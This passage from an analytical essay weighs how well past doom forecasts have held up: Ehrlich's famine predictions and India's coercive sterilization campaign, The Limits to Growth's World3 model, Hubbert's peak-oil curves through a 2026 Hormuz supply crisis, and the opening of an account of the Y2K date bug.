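The other defence is that Ehrlich was right about the larger danger. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009), in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, called the book's basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier, and Ehrlich said the book had been too optimistic, given climate change and toxic pollution. His views on such matters deserved a hearing. Mongabay's *Paul Ehrlich, Population Bomb ecologist, dies at 93* (2026) credits his research on extinction risk and shrinking habitats with shaping how ecologists think, but calls the famine forecasts too stark. Species loss is a different harm from famine, however, and evidence of it does not support a forecast of famine. A warning that climate change or exhausted groundwater will one day cut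 harvests may prove correct, but it would be a new warning and need its own evidence.

In 2023 Ehrlich wrote that he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones". Part of the scientific establishment seems to have agreed. On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) replied on 3 December that a scientific journal should have dealt seriously with forecasts that proved wrong. She gave Ehrlich credit for being specific enough to check, and pointed out that in 2025 physicists confirmed a prediction about black holes that Stephen Hawking had made in 1971. Her title goes too far, given the ecology, but she is right about the famines.

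The famine forecast in *The Population Bomb* is best described as "overtaken". India was short of food and dependent on American wheat in the mid-1960s, but better farming more than offset the pressure of its growing population. "Averted" would give the book too much credit, because Borlaug had been breeding wheat since the 1940s and India had imported the seed two years before Ehrlich published. The book's claim that nothing could stop the famines was wrong, and the wheat that would disprove it was already planted when the book came out.

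### Sterilization in India

In his last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", Ehrlich argued that people would still be better fed, better housed and happier because of the effort to slow population growth. But India's later effort to slow its population growth seriously harmed people.

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, suspended normal democratic politics and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay drove a campaign to bring down the birth rate. Many local officials met their sterilization quotas by rounding up men, withholding ration cards and housing permits, and threatening people's jobs. The Breakthrough Institute counts more than 6 million sterilizations in 1976 alone, and Demsas more than 8 million over 1976 and 1977. Hundreds of men, and possibly thousands, died from botched operations and infections. The poor suffered most. India's population still grew by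 about a quarter between 1971 and 1981.

Accounts differ on how much Ehrlich contributed to oppressive policies. Air & Space/Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* blames *The Population Bomb* for triggering a wave of repression around the world. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, makes the weaker claim that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced such policies.

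The dates support the cautious version, since India had run an official birth control programme since 1951, and Ehrlich reported that Indians were already discussing compulsory sterilization for fathers of three or more children. Foreign funding also predated his book. *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* recounts that governments, foundations, the World Bank and the United Nations invested heavily in family planning after the Second World War, on the grounds that poor countries needed lower birth rates to develop. The Breakthrough Institute presents the Ford Foundation's work in India as a response to Ehrlich's book, but Douglas Ensminger, who led that work, had been there since 1951 and left in 1970.

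The sterilisation campaign would probably have gone ahead without Ehrlich's book, because Sanjay Gandhi would still have had the programme, the quotas and the emergency powers. But the book may well have made Western governments and donors readier to accept the campaign.

Ehrlich's responsibility for what he recommended is a separate matter. He wanted the United States to pressure India into sterilizing fathers of large families and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help.

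The Paddocks' triage proposal might have killed far more people if Washington had adopted it. In 1966 the United States sent India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop. The proposal would have ended those shipments just before India could do without them.

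## The Limits to Growth and the dates it did and did not give

In 1970 the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, businessmen and officials, asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how population, industry and the environment affect one another. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) concluded that if existing growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industry. It added that people could still prevent this, and that they would have a better chance the sooner they started.

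*The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies, and critics still list it with Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) groups the two as forecasts of doom but names a missed date only for Ehrlich's book. The best-known missed dates that critics attribute to *The Limits to Growth* are not in it, although some of its projections have failed.

### How World3 works

The conclusions came from World3, a computer model that calculates how population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution change between 1900 and 2100. To keep the model simple, the researchers treated the world as one country with one kind of resource and one kind of long-lasting pollution.

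Two feedback loops drive growth. People have children, who later have children of their own, and factories make machines, some of which go into new factories. Deaths and worn-out machines slow this growth, but in the 1960s there were far too few of them to stop it. Population was growing by about 2% a year and industrial output by 7%, fast enough for output to double every ten years.

Growth in World3 eventually undermines itself. Industry supplies farmers with tractors and fertilizer, but it also uses up resources, and its pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives. As resources run down, each ton takes more machinery to extract. According to Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), extraction takes 5% of capital until about half the original resources are gone, and 50% by the time 30% are left. Too little capital then remains to replace factories as they wear out, so industry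 shrinks, and farming and health care shrink with it.

Delays cause growth to overshoot the limit instead of levelling off below it. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children each, because so many young people have yet to become parents. Some pollutants take 20 years to make anyone ill, and in that time an industry growing by 7% a year almost quadruples. Meadows and colleagues compared growth with such delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

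### The standard run

In the best-known run of the model, the "standard run", people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. The researchers assumed that the world's resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. They left the vertical scales off their graphs, made the time scale deliberately vague and wrote that the exact timing "is not meaningful". Readers can still estimate dates from the curves, and Turner gives approximate ones.

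| Event in the standard run | Date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per person starts to fall sharply | About 2015 | It is higher than in 2015 |
| The death rate starts to rise | About 2020 | It rose during the Covid-19 pandemic, then fell back |
| Population starts to fall, by about half a billion a decade | About 2030 | The date has not arrived |

The standard run shows almost nothing but growth before 2015. By 2026, the decline it projected should have been under way for about a decade, and it is not.

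Meadows and colleagues would not have accepted this as a test of their book, because they wrote that none of the runs was a prediction. They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will rise and then fall, without knowing when it will land. They changed their assumptions to see whether the pattern of growth and collapse depended on them. When they doubled the resources, pollution rather than resource depletion ended growth. When they also added recycling and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the world ran short of farmland. Also adding higher crop yields and perfect birth control postponed the collapse, but it still came before 2100.

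*The Limits to Growth* did set one deadline. It predicted that without major changes, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", or by about 2072.

### How a table became a forecast

The claim that *The Limits to Growth* predicted empty oil wells and mines by the 1990s comes from a table of known reserves. The table estimates how long each resource would last under three assumptions: constant use, use growing at its then-current rate, and the same growth with five times the known reserves.

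| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 years | 9 years | 29 years |
| Oil | 31 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Copper | 36 years | 21 years | 48 years |
| Chromium | 420 years | 95 years | 154 years |

If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a yearly rate r, they last ln(rs + 1) / r years. For oil, s was 31 and r was 3.9%, which gives 20 years, or 1990 when counted from 1970. The same calculation for gold gives 1979.

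*The Limits to Growth* warned that actual supplies would depend on "factors much more complicated" than these figures could express, and illustrated this with a separate model of chromium. In the model, better mining technology at first makes poorer ores usable and keeps the price low. Later the price rises, and people use less chromium and switch to other metals. The chromium lasts 125 years instead of 95.

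Many readers ignored the warning. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) traces the misreading to three economists who reviewed the book in the New York Times in 1972. Later critics, including the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, quoted the column that assumed growing use but left out the one that assumed larger reserves. By 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the claim that the book had forecast a collapse by 2000, although no graph in the book turns down until after that year.

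Turner's defence of the table is only partly convincing. He points out that its figures came from the US Bureau of Mines, but the researchers calculated the lifetimes for growing use themselves. Read as a forecast, the column that critics left out is wrong too, because its dates of 1999 for gold, 2018 for copper and 2020 for oil have also passed. Since 1970 the world has burned more than a trillion barrels of oil, over twice the reserves in the table, yet known reserves have more than tripled. Oil use roughly doubled in fifty years, whereas growth of 3.9% a year would have multiplied it by seven. The table correctly calculates what would happen if growth continued and reserves did not keep up, but it did not forecast that either would happen.

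Critics who said in the 1990s that the collapse had failed to arrive made a separate mistake by judging the forecast before its date. Some readers of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, have done the same. A forecast can lose credibility before its date only if something it implies should happen earlier does not. The standard run implied growth until about 2015, so continued growth in the 1990s was no evidence against it.

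### Comparisons with data

Continued growth was not much evidence for the standard run either, although several researchers have treated it that way.

In 2008 Turner compared three runs with data for 1970 to 2000: the standard run, a run with every technical improvement, and a "stabilized world" in which people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output. The standard run fitted best overall, and its figure for food per person in 2000 was about 5% off. Its population figure was close partly because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out.

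Turner found much the same with data up to 2010, and warned that the early stages of collapse could come within a decade or might already have begun. But his evidence on resource depletion, which causes the collapse in the standard run, was ambiguous. The data matched the standard run when he used a low estimate of the world's original energy resources, but matched the run with every technical improvement when he used an estimate two and a half times as high.

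Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared data on ten variables with four runs of a 2004 version of World3. To count as a close fit, a run had to be within 20% of the latest figure and within 50% of its rate of change, with an average error of no more than 20%. The two closest runs were the one with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution crisis, and the technology run, in which rising costs cause a decline but no collapse. In both, growth in industrial output stops within about a decade of the study. The standard run was no longer one of the two closest.

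In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted World3 to about fifty years of data. A program varied 35 of the model's parameters, such as how long factories last, and kept the values that brought it closest to the data. This reduced the total error by 18% compared with the standard run. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of its peaks are higher and come a few years later. Because they kept the model's structure, their result improves the estimate of when World3 collapses but doesn't test whether the world works like World3. On their measure, the standard run fitted slightly better than the doubled-resources run, the reverse of Herrington's ranking.

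The rankings are unstable because the four runs are so similar up to 2020. Herrington notes that they diverge much more after that, and that even the worst-fitting run was often not far from the data. All four start with decades of growth, as would almost any model fitted to the years 1900 to 1970.

Suppose someone in 1970 thinks growth is equally likely to end in collapse before 2100 or to continue past it. Suppose also that growth has a 90% chance of lasting until 2015 if collapse is coming and a 95% chance if it is not. Forty-five years of growth then lower the probability of collapse from 50% to 49%. These comparisons also tested World3 runs only against one another. None included a rival model in which growth continues past 2100, so they could not show that World3 was better than such a model.

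### Prices and technology

Economists objected to the model from the start. In 1973 William Nordhaus criticised the earlier MIT model that the researchers built World3 on, and accused its designer of measuring without data. Herrington reports that Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen thought the lack of prices was a serious flaw. Like Julian Simon, they expected people to find substitutes for scarce materials, because higher prices would reward the search. Solow also expected governments to tax and regulate pollution as it got worse. A group at the University of Sussex argued that the researchers had underestimated people's ability to invent solutions.

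The objection about technology is easiest to see in the runs meant to answer it, where each improvement happens only once, in 1975. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets only two doublings of industry, or about 20 years at 7% growth. If pollution per unit fell by 7% every year instead, total pollution would hardly rise. The same difference between one-time and continuing improvement decided the outcome for Malthus, because population growth could cancel the gains from a single better plough but not from a steady stream of improvements.

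The modellers had several answers to the economists. Turner says World3 did not need explicit prices, because the researchers had based its responses to scarcity on how real economies had behaved. Meadows and colleagues had also pointed out that removing pollution gets more expensive as more of it is removed. At one sugar plant, removing the first 30% of the organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound, but at 95% each further pound cost $60. Later versions of the model allowed technology to keep improving, at rates well above the historical average. This was a considerable concession to the economists, since the technology run in the 2004 version no longer ends in collapse.

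Critics also showed that changing three industrial parameters by 10% altered the results considerably. When Turner repeated the test, the collapse came later but still happened. This supports the researchers' claim that the general pattern is more reliable than the dates, at least within their model.

The economists have been right about resources so far. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run had assumed, and Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, came to expect that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth instead. Prices do much less to limit pollution, because polluters don't have to pay for the damage unless a government makes them. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, mostly indirect, equal 6.4% of world economic output.

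But World3 is weak evidence for a pollution crisis. The researchers had almost no data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they chose a plausible curve on which pollution has almost no effect at ten times the 1970 level and does great harm at a hundred times. They found that other curves led to the same general pattern. Even so, estimating how much damage greenhouse gases will do requires climate research rather than this model.

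### The verdicts

*The Limits to Growth* did not forecast that oil and metals would run out by the 1990s or that collapse would come by 2000, so critics cannot count either as a failed forecast.

*The Limits to Growth* predicted a world population of about seven billion by 2000. The population was 6.1 billion that year and reached seven billion in 2011.

The resource shortage in the standard run counts as "overtaken" so far, because new discoveries, better extraction and slower growth in demand have outweighed depletion. The best evidence for "late" would be a steep rise in the share of capital that goes into extraction, but that share is only about 5 to 10% for oil in Turner's figures. Turner also warned that collapse might begin within a decade, but it had not begun when that decade ended in 2024.

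The book also contained a deadline for action. In one run, people adopt all the stabilizing policies in 2000 instead of 1975, which is too late to prevent shortages before 2100. In the 2004 version, which assumes more optimistic technology, starting in 2002 is soon enough. The deadline therefore depended heavily on what the researchers assumed about technology.

The main warning of *The Limits to Growth*, that growth will end in decline by about 2072 unless people change course, is still open. The United Nations expects population to peak around 2080, only a few years later. If the peak comes a little early because people want fewer children, the population half of the book's forecast will come true without any collapse. A long fall in industrial output and food per person would be much better evidence that the book was right.

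## Peak oil

Peak oil is the idea that oil production must reach a maximum and then decline for good, because the supply is finite. Forecasters have applied it to single countries and to the whole world, usually giving a date for the peak. Their warnings are easier to check than those in *The Limits to Growth*, because they concern a single fuel and governments record its output every year.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons gave a similar warning about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). British coal use was growing by about 3.5% a year. Jevons calculated that at this rate the country would burn more coal in the next 110 years than the 83 billion tons geologists thought miners could reach. He expected the rising cost of mining deeper coal, rather than empty mines, to check Britain's growth within a century. British output did peak in 1913, at 287 million tons, and the last deep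 mine closed in 2015. Most of the coal was still underground, because oil, gas and cheaper foreign coal had replaced it. Jevons had considered petroleum and dismissed it as even scarcer than coal.

### Hubbert's method

The best-known forecast came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who presented it at an oil industry meeting in Texas. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) begins with growth rates. American crude output grew by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, so no finite resource can sustain such growth for long.

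Hubbert then used the facts that the graph of yearly output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and that the area under it equals all the oil people ever extract. Anyone who can estimate that total can therefore sketch the rest of the curve.

Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand. He formally adopted an equation only in 1982, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. It was the logistic equation, which a Belgian demographer had devised for population growth:

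yearly output = bQ(1 − Q/Qmax)

Q is the oil extracted so far, Qmax is the total that people will ever extract, and b is the growth rate while oil is still plentiful. At first the bracket is close to 1, so output grows roughly in proportion to Q. As the good fields run down, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Output is zero at Q = 0 and Q = Qmax and symmetrical between those points, so it peaks when half of Qmax has been extracted.

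By January 1956 the United States had extracted 52.5 billion barrels, and it was producing 2.42 billion a year. For any assumed Qmax, those two numbers fix b, and the wait until the peak is

years to peak = ln(Qmax/Q − 1) / b

| Total US oil (Qmax) | Halfway mark | Peak from the equation | Peak on Hubbert's 1956 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion barrels | 75 billion | 1964 | about 1965 |
| 200 billion barrels | 100 billion | 1972 | about 1970 |
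| 400 billion barrels | 200 billion | 1991 | not drawn |

Hubbert thought 150 billion barrels was the most likely total for US oil production, but he also tried 200 billion in case that was too low. The extra 50 billion equaled eight fields the size of East Texas, then the country's most famous giant oil field. But it moved the halfway point by only 25 billion barrels, or about eight years of production at about 3 billion barrels a year. Hubbert's curves showed the peak moving back five years, because he drew them by hand and they did not have to peak exactly halfway.

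The method's main attraction was that a forecaster could underestimate the country's oil by a quarter and still miss the date of the peak by only a few years.

### The American record

American oil output peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. It then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion in 2008, even though oil prices rose enormously in the 1970s. Admirers who called Hubbert a prophet tended to forget that the 1970 date came from his higher estimate, and that the one he thought likelier had given 1965. Still, few people in the industry had expected a peak so soon.

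After 2008 output rose again. It passed the old record in 2018, with 4.0 billion barrels, and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming calculates that the 2019 figure was more than 13 times the output on Hubbert's preferred curve for that year, and more than 6 times the output on his higher one. By 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher estimate of the total. Output dipped during the pandemic, then set new records, and was about 4.8 billion barrels in 2024.

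These figures are slightly unfair to Hubbert because they include Alaska, and his forecast was for the contiguous 48 states. But Alaska has produced only about 20 billion barrels, so the other states have passed 200 billion without it.

The new oil came mostly from shale and other rocks so dense that oil barely moves through them. Drillers turn the well sideways so it runs through the oil-bearing layer for a mile or more. They then pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock. Both techniques were decades old, but companies combined them on a large scale for oil only when the price was high enough to pay for it. Crude rose from about $20 a barrel at the start of 2002 to $147 in July 2008.

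Shale drilling showed that Qmax, the amount of oil worth extracting, depends on price and technology, even though the amount in the rock is fixed. Hubbert had counted only oil that companies could produce with the methods of 1956, which recovered about a third of what was underground. He expected better methods to come slowly and to soften the decline without moving the peak much. He was right about the next 15 years. Later, the high prices that peak-oil writers took as a sign of scarcity also paid for the drilling that relieved it. Economists had made a similar argument against the World3 model.

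Hubbert's own paper describes two peaks in Illinois oil output. After 1905, drillers there looked for oil by studying rock at the surface, and once they had found what they could that way, output declined for about 25 years. In 1937 companies brought in seismographs, which map buried rock by timing echoes. By 1940 output had reached a second peak, about four times as high as the first. A single curve fitted to Illinois output in 1930 would have missed most of the state's oil. Hubbert expected a third cycle there.

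For the whole country he nevertheless followed the pattern of Ohio, where output had peaked in about 1896 and slowly declined. That choice was defensible because fields in a large country peak at different times, so a surge in one state usually has little effect on national output, and because by 1956 companies had already searched almost everywhere with seismographs. But a new technique that works in many states at once can noticeably raise national output. Shale drilling even revived production in Ohio, which produced more oil in 2019 than at its peak in the 1890s.

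### Dates for the world

Hubbert estimated the world's total oil at 1,250 billion barrels and predicted that production would peak in about 2000. The total was uncertain even then, because it included 375 billion barrels for the Middle East, where a leading estimate from a few years earlier had been 155 billion. In 1974 Hubbert brought the predicted peak forward to 1995, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that world output could probably rise for only another six or eight years.

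Neither date proved correct, and interest faded until 1998, when oil was unusually cheap. That year the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast in *Scientific American* that production of conventional oil would peak before 2010. Conventional oil flows from ordinary wells, unlike oil from tar sands or shale. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, half-jokingly chose Thanksgiving Day 2005 for the world peak and later moved it to 16 December.

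Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, thought Saudi Arabia's oil fields were close to decline. In August 2005, when oil was about $65 a barrel, he bet the New York Times columnist John Tierney $5,000 that it would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Tierney modeled the bet on Julian Simon's with Paul Ehrlich, and Simon's widow took a share of Tierney's side.

| Forecast | Date | What happened |
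|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | World peak about 2000 | Conventional crude levelled off about five years later, at twice the height he expected |
| Hubbert, 1974 | World peak in 1995 | Output kept rising |
| Carter, 1977 | World peak in 1983–85 | Output dipped in the early 1980s as buyers cut back, then passed its old level |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Conventional peak before 2010 | Roughly right for conventional crude, wrong for oil as a whole |
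| Deffeyes, 2005 | World peak in late 2005 | World oil use rose from about 84 million barrels a day in 2005 to 100 million in 2024 |
| Simmons, 2005 | $200 a barrel in 2010 | About $71 in 2005 dollars |

Simmons died in 2010, and his estate paid. The bet is weak evidence about geology, because he needed the price to triple within five years and could have lost even if Saudi output had begun to fall. Campbell and Laherrère were more accurate about price than about supply. Their article was titled "The End of Cheap Oil", and for most of the next 25 years oil cost far more than it had in 1998.

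### Whether the theory was flawed from the start

Deming thinks Hubbert's successes were luck. From 1941 onwards, Hubbert wrote that the output of a resource could pass through "one or more maxima", and Deming argues that this admission invalidates the method. If output can peak more than once, a curve with one peak cannot show when the oil will run low. A good fit can also mislead. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, closely followed a Hubbert curve, but it fell because customers switched to other fuels, and much of the coal is still in the ground.

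Some of Hubbert's critics understood this at the time. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez, an oil economist, predicted that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, and cited a government figure of 300 billion. Vincent McKelvey, who later ran the US Geological Survey, argued that human ingenuity could enlarge resources by an unpredictable amount. He lost that job in 1978, after the Carter administration had adopted a view of oil close to Hubbert's.

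Deming also blames Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert belonged to the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers rather than markets to run the economy. This may explain why he paid so little attention to prices, but it has no bearing on whether his curve was right.

Deming goes too far in saying that no such forecast could have any predictive value. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* credits Hubbert with "prescient and unwelcome" forecasts of a growing American dependence on imported oil. Gonzalez's 300 billion barrels was a better estimate of the total, but in the logistic equation it gives a peak in 1983, thirteen years after output turned down. Gonzalez did not use the equation, so 1983 was not his forecast. A government planning its oil imports for 1970 to 2008 would still have done better with Hubbert's curve than with a general faith in ingenuity.

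The argument that the theory still holds depends on conventional crude. On the blog Economics from the Top Down, the political economist Blair Fix argued in 2020 that world output of conventional crude peaked in 2005, close to Hubbert's date. Hubbert had underestimated how much there was, but the world also used it faster than he expected, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Fix admits this may have been luck. He puts more trust in a model by John Hallock and colleagues, whose lowest scenario stayed within 2% of actual output for two decades. The model projects that conventional output will fall back to its 1960 level by 2040.

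So far, that model has mostly been tested against a plateau, which is much easier to match than a collapse. Geology also may not have caused the plateau in conventional oil, since Middle Eastern producers held back output for long periods and lost some customers to shale. People call oil "conventional" largely because older techniques can extract it, so counting only conventional oil leaves out much of what new techniques have added.

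Fix also forecast oil production in the United States. He added 200 billion barrels of shale oil to Hubbert's higher estimate and got a second peak in about 2020, followed by a steep decline. Output has instead risen above its 2019 level. The 200 billion was a guess, a fifth of the trillion barrels that Hubbert listed for American "oil shales". Those are mostly Colorado rocks containing solid organic matter that turns into oil only when heated, and hardly anyone has produced oil from them. The shale boom came from different rocks, which already held liquid oil.

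### From peak supply to peak demand

Deming expects oil to reach its final peak as nuclear power gradually replaces it. Many forecasters now agree that falling demand will cause the peak, though they mostly expect electric cars to reduce that demand. Unlike the peak in the old warning, this one would harm only countries and companies that depend on selling oil.

The most widely quoted dates for peak oil demand come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich, oil-importing governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the 2021 outlook, an early peak depended on countries meeting their climate pledges, and under existing policies demand levelled off only in the 2030s. By 2024, all three of the agency's scenarios had demand peaking before 2030. The Deep Dive's *Global Oil Demand May Keep Rising for Decades, Energy Agency Now Says* simplifies this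 record by describing the agency as repeatedly forecasting, from 2021 to 2024, that demand would peak before 2030.

In 2025 the IEA brought back a scenario, last used in 2019, that assumes governments add no new policies. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that oil demand in this scenario rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. Bloomberg's *IEA Now Says Oil Consumption Could Keep Growing to 2050* (2025) attributes the difference largely to slower sales of electric cars. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called peak demand "nonsensical", and The Star's *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025) presents the revived scenario as a concession to Washington.

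Whatever the motive, the agency had not dropped its earlier view. In the scenario that includes announced policies, demand still peaked at 102 million barrels a day around 2030, and the projection for 2050 rose only from 93 to 97 million. The IEA says that none of its scenarios is a forecast, which is technically true, but governments and investors still use them as forecasts.

The main scenarios in the IEA's 2026 outlook, published in November, changed little, according to Evans's Carbon Brief article *IEA* (2026). Under announced policies, oil demand would be just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. In a new scenario, where governments respond to the year's oil crisis by speeding up electrification, demand would be 97 million in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* in The Jerusalem Post. OPEC, the exporters' organization,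 expects 124 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026).

Much of that gap depends on what governments decide about cars and fuel, so a new law can move the date of the peak by years. The best factor to watch is the electric share of new car sales, which passed a fifth worldwide in 2024 and is still rising. But trucks, aircraft and plastics also use a great deal of oil.

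### The Hormuz crisis

World oil supply fell sharply in 2026 because of war, not depletion. The war with Iran curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Flows fell from about 20 million barrels a day before the war to 9.6 million in May. By then Gulf producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day of production, and the price of North Sea crude had reached $144 a barrel, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of output, or about four weeks of world consumption.

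Prices and forecasts point to the closed strait, rather than depleted fields, as the cause of this drop, although it could pass for the start of Hubbert's decline on a graph of yearly output. The price of North Sea crude fell by more than $40 between May and mid-June as the United States and Iran approached a deal that could reopen the strait, according to UBC's *Oil demand weakens as US-Iran deal cools prices*. Even in August, when fighting had resumed and the strait was still closed, the IEA expected supply to rebound from 102 million barrels a day in 2026 to 110 million in 2027, as Mazumder reports for the fuel news service Engine. After 1970, American output kept falling for decades, even in peacetime and at high prices, and no treaty could have reversed the depletion of its fields.

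In 1973 Arab states cut off oil to the United States over its support for Israel. Prices quadrupled and drivers queued for petrol. Many Americans took the shortage as proof of Hubbert's theory, although its cause was political. Geology did make the embargo more damaging, because American output was already falling and imports had risen to replace it.

The crisis of 2026 could also produce a peak. In August, the IEA expected oil demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day over the year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. If buyers who switch to electric cars never switch back, 2025 might remain the year of highest consumption. Because the Gulf's wells could still produce more, this would be a peak in demand, even if it looked like Hubbert's peak on a graph.

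### The verdicts

Everyone in this dispute accepts that oil is finite. That claim gives no date that could turn out to be wrong, and it does not show whether people will extract a tenth of the oil in the ground or two-thirds.

Individual oil fields are still being depleted. According to the IEA's 2025 figures, the world needs about 20 million barrels a day of output from new projects by 2035, even if demand peaks around 2030. So far, new techniques and new kinds of oil have more than replaced the lost output worldwide. The warning that total supply would soon decline was therefore "overtaken". A small part of it may have been "averted", because the American government, fearing shortages in the 1970s, paid for early research on drilling in shale, though mainly for gas.

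The single curve was "mistaken", because any new technique can start another cycle, as the seismograph did in Illinois.

Hubbert's higher estimate for the United States gave the right year for a production peak that was not surpassed for almost half a century. His date of 2000 for the world peak in conventional crude was slightly early, and Campbell and Laherrère's was about right. So far, every predicted date for a peak in all oil has been wrong.

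The forecast of social collapse came mostly from Hubbert's successors. In 1956 Hubbert wrote that a peak need not leave industrial countries short of fuel, because they could make liquid fuels from coal and shale, and he hoped nuclear power would take over. In 2006 Deffeyes warned that the world would be back in the Stone Age by 2025. A more careful 2005 report for the US Department of Energy, led by Robert Hirsch, concluded that governments should begin a crash programme of substitutes 20 years before the peak to avoid serious shortages.

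Forecasters expected a lasting fall in total oil supply to cause collapse. That fall never came, so this forecast was "overtaken" too. The loss of about 4% of world supply in 2026 is a partial test of what such a fall might do. It has been expensive and has cut consumption, but industrial economies have not collapsed. The test is only partial because those economies had stockpiles and could expect the oil to come back.

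## Y2K: a known date and a repair effort

Y2K, short for "year 2000", was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year. The date was known decades ahead, unlike the date of peak oil, which forecasters had to estimate. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none would have happened anyway.

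### The fault

Suppose a bank lends $1,000 in 1998 at 10% simple interest, and its computer works out the interest in 2000.

| How the computer handles years | Calculation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 2000 − 1998 = 2 years | $200 |
| Two digits | 00 − 98 = −98 years | −$9,800 |
| Two digits, with "00" to "50" read as 2000 to 2050 | 2000 − 1998 = 2 years | $200 |

If the program stores years as two digits, the bank appears to owe its borrower $9,800. If the program also ignores minus signs, it charges the borrower for 98 years instead.

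Computers also compare dates to see which is earlier. Thomas (2017), who worked on the repairs, describes systems that stored dates in the order year, month, day to make them sortable. New Year's Day 2000 becomes 000101, which sorts ahead of every date in the 1900s. A contributor to *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, an online discussion from 1985, gave the example of a backup file made on 1 October 1999 that a company wants to keep for four months. Because the expiry year is stored as "00", the computer treats the file as long expired and deletes it the next morning.

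The best repair was to store all four digits of the year. Where there was no room for them, programmers used the method in the table's last row, which The Conversation describes. It works until about 2050.

The calendar fixed when "99" would turn into "00", so nobody could dispute the date. But programs that looked ahead would fail sooner. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls working at a bank in 1986 when his boss noticed this problem in its new accounting software. The software would fail first on 180-day deposits, 180 days before the new year, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on ordinary accounts. The directors had already approved the software and refused to change it. The boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

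### From Bemer to de Jager

Programmers adopted two-digit years when they stored data on 80-column punch cards, and they kept the practice after the cards fell out of use. Four-digit years had been possible since the late 1950s because of Robert Bemer, who helped create the business programming language COBOL. According to *Y2K* (Taylor, 1999), he added a feature that allowed them because a group of Mormons wanted to use computers for genealogy and needed dates from other centuries. In 1997 Bemer said that nobody would have been worried if programmers had written "PIC 9999", the COBOL code for a four-digit number, instead of "PIC 99", the code for a two-digit one.

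Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, according to the Computer History Museum, with little effect. In 1993 staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, set their computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and the missile alert system crashed. In *Doomsday 2000*, published that September, the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager (1993) compared the industry to a driver watching a crash he could no longer avoid. He predicted that the faulty date format would cost billions of dollars in programming work, but the actual cost was far higher.

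Engineers claimed that many systems would fail or give wrong answers unless someone repaired them. The popular claim was that civilization would stop. In a poll from early 1999 that Taylor reports, 59% of Americans expected equipment with computers to fail, but only 9% expected the end of the world as they knew it.

Some engineers encouraged the popular version. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, de Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine every program in the world going on strike, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no business. The passage begins "Unless they are fixed", but that condition is easy to forget after such a list.

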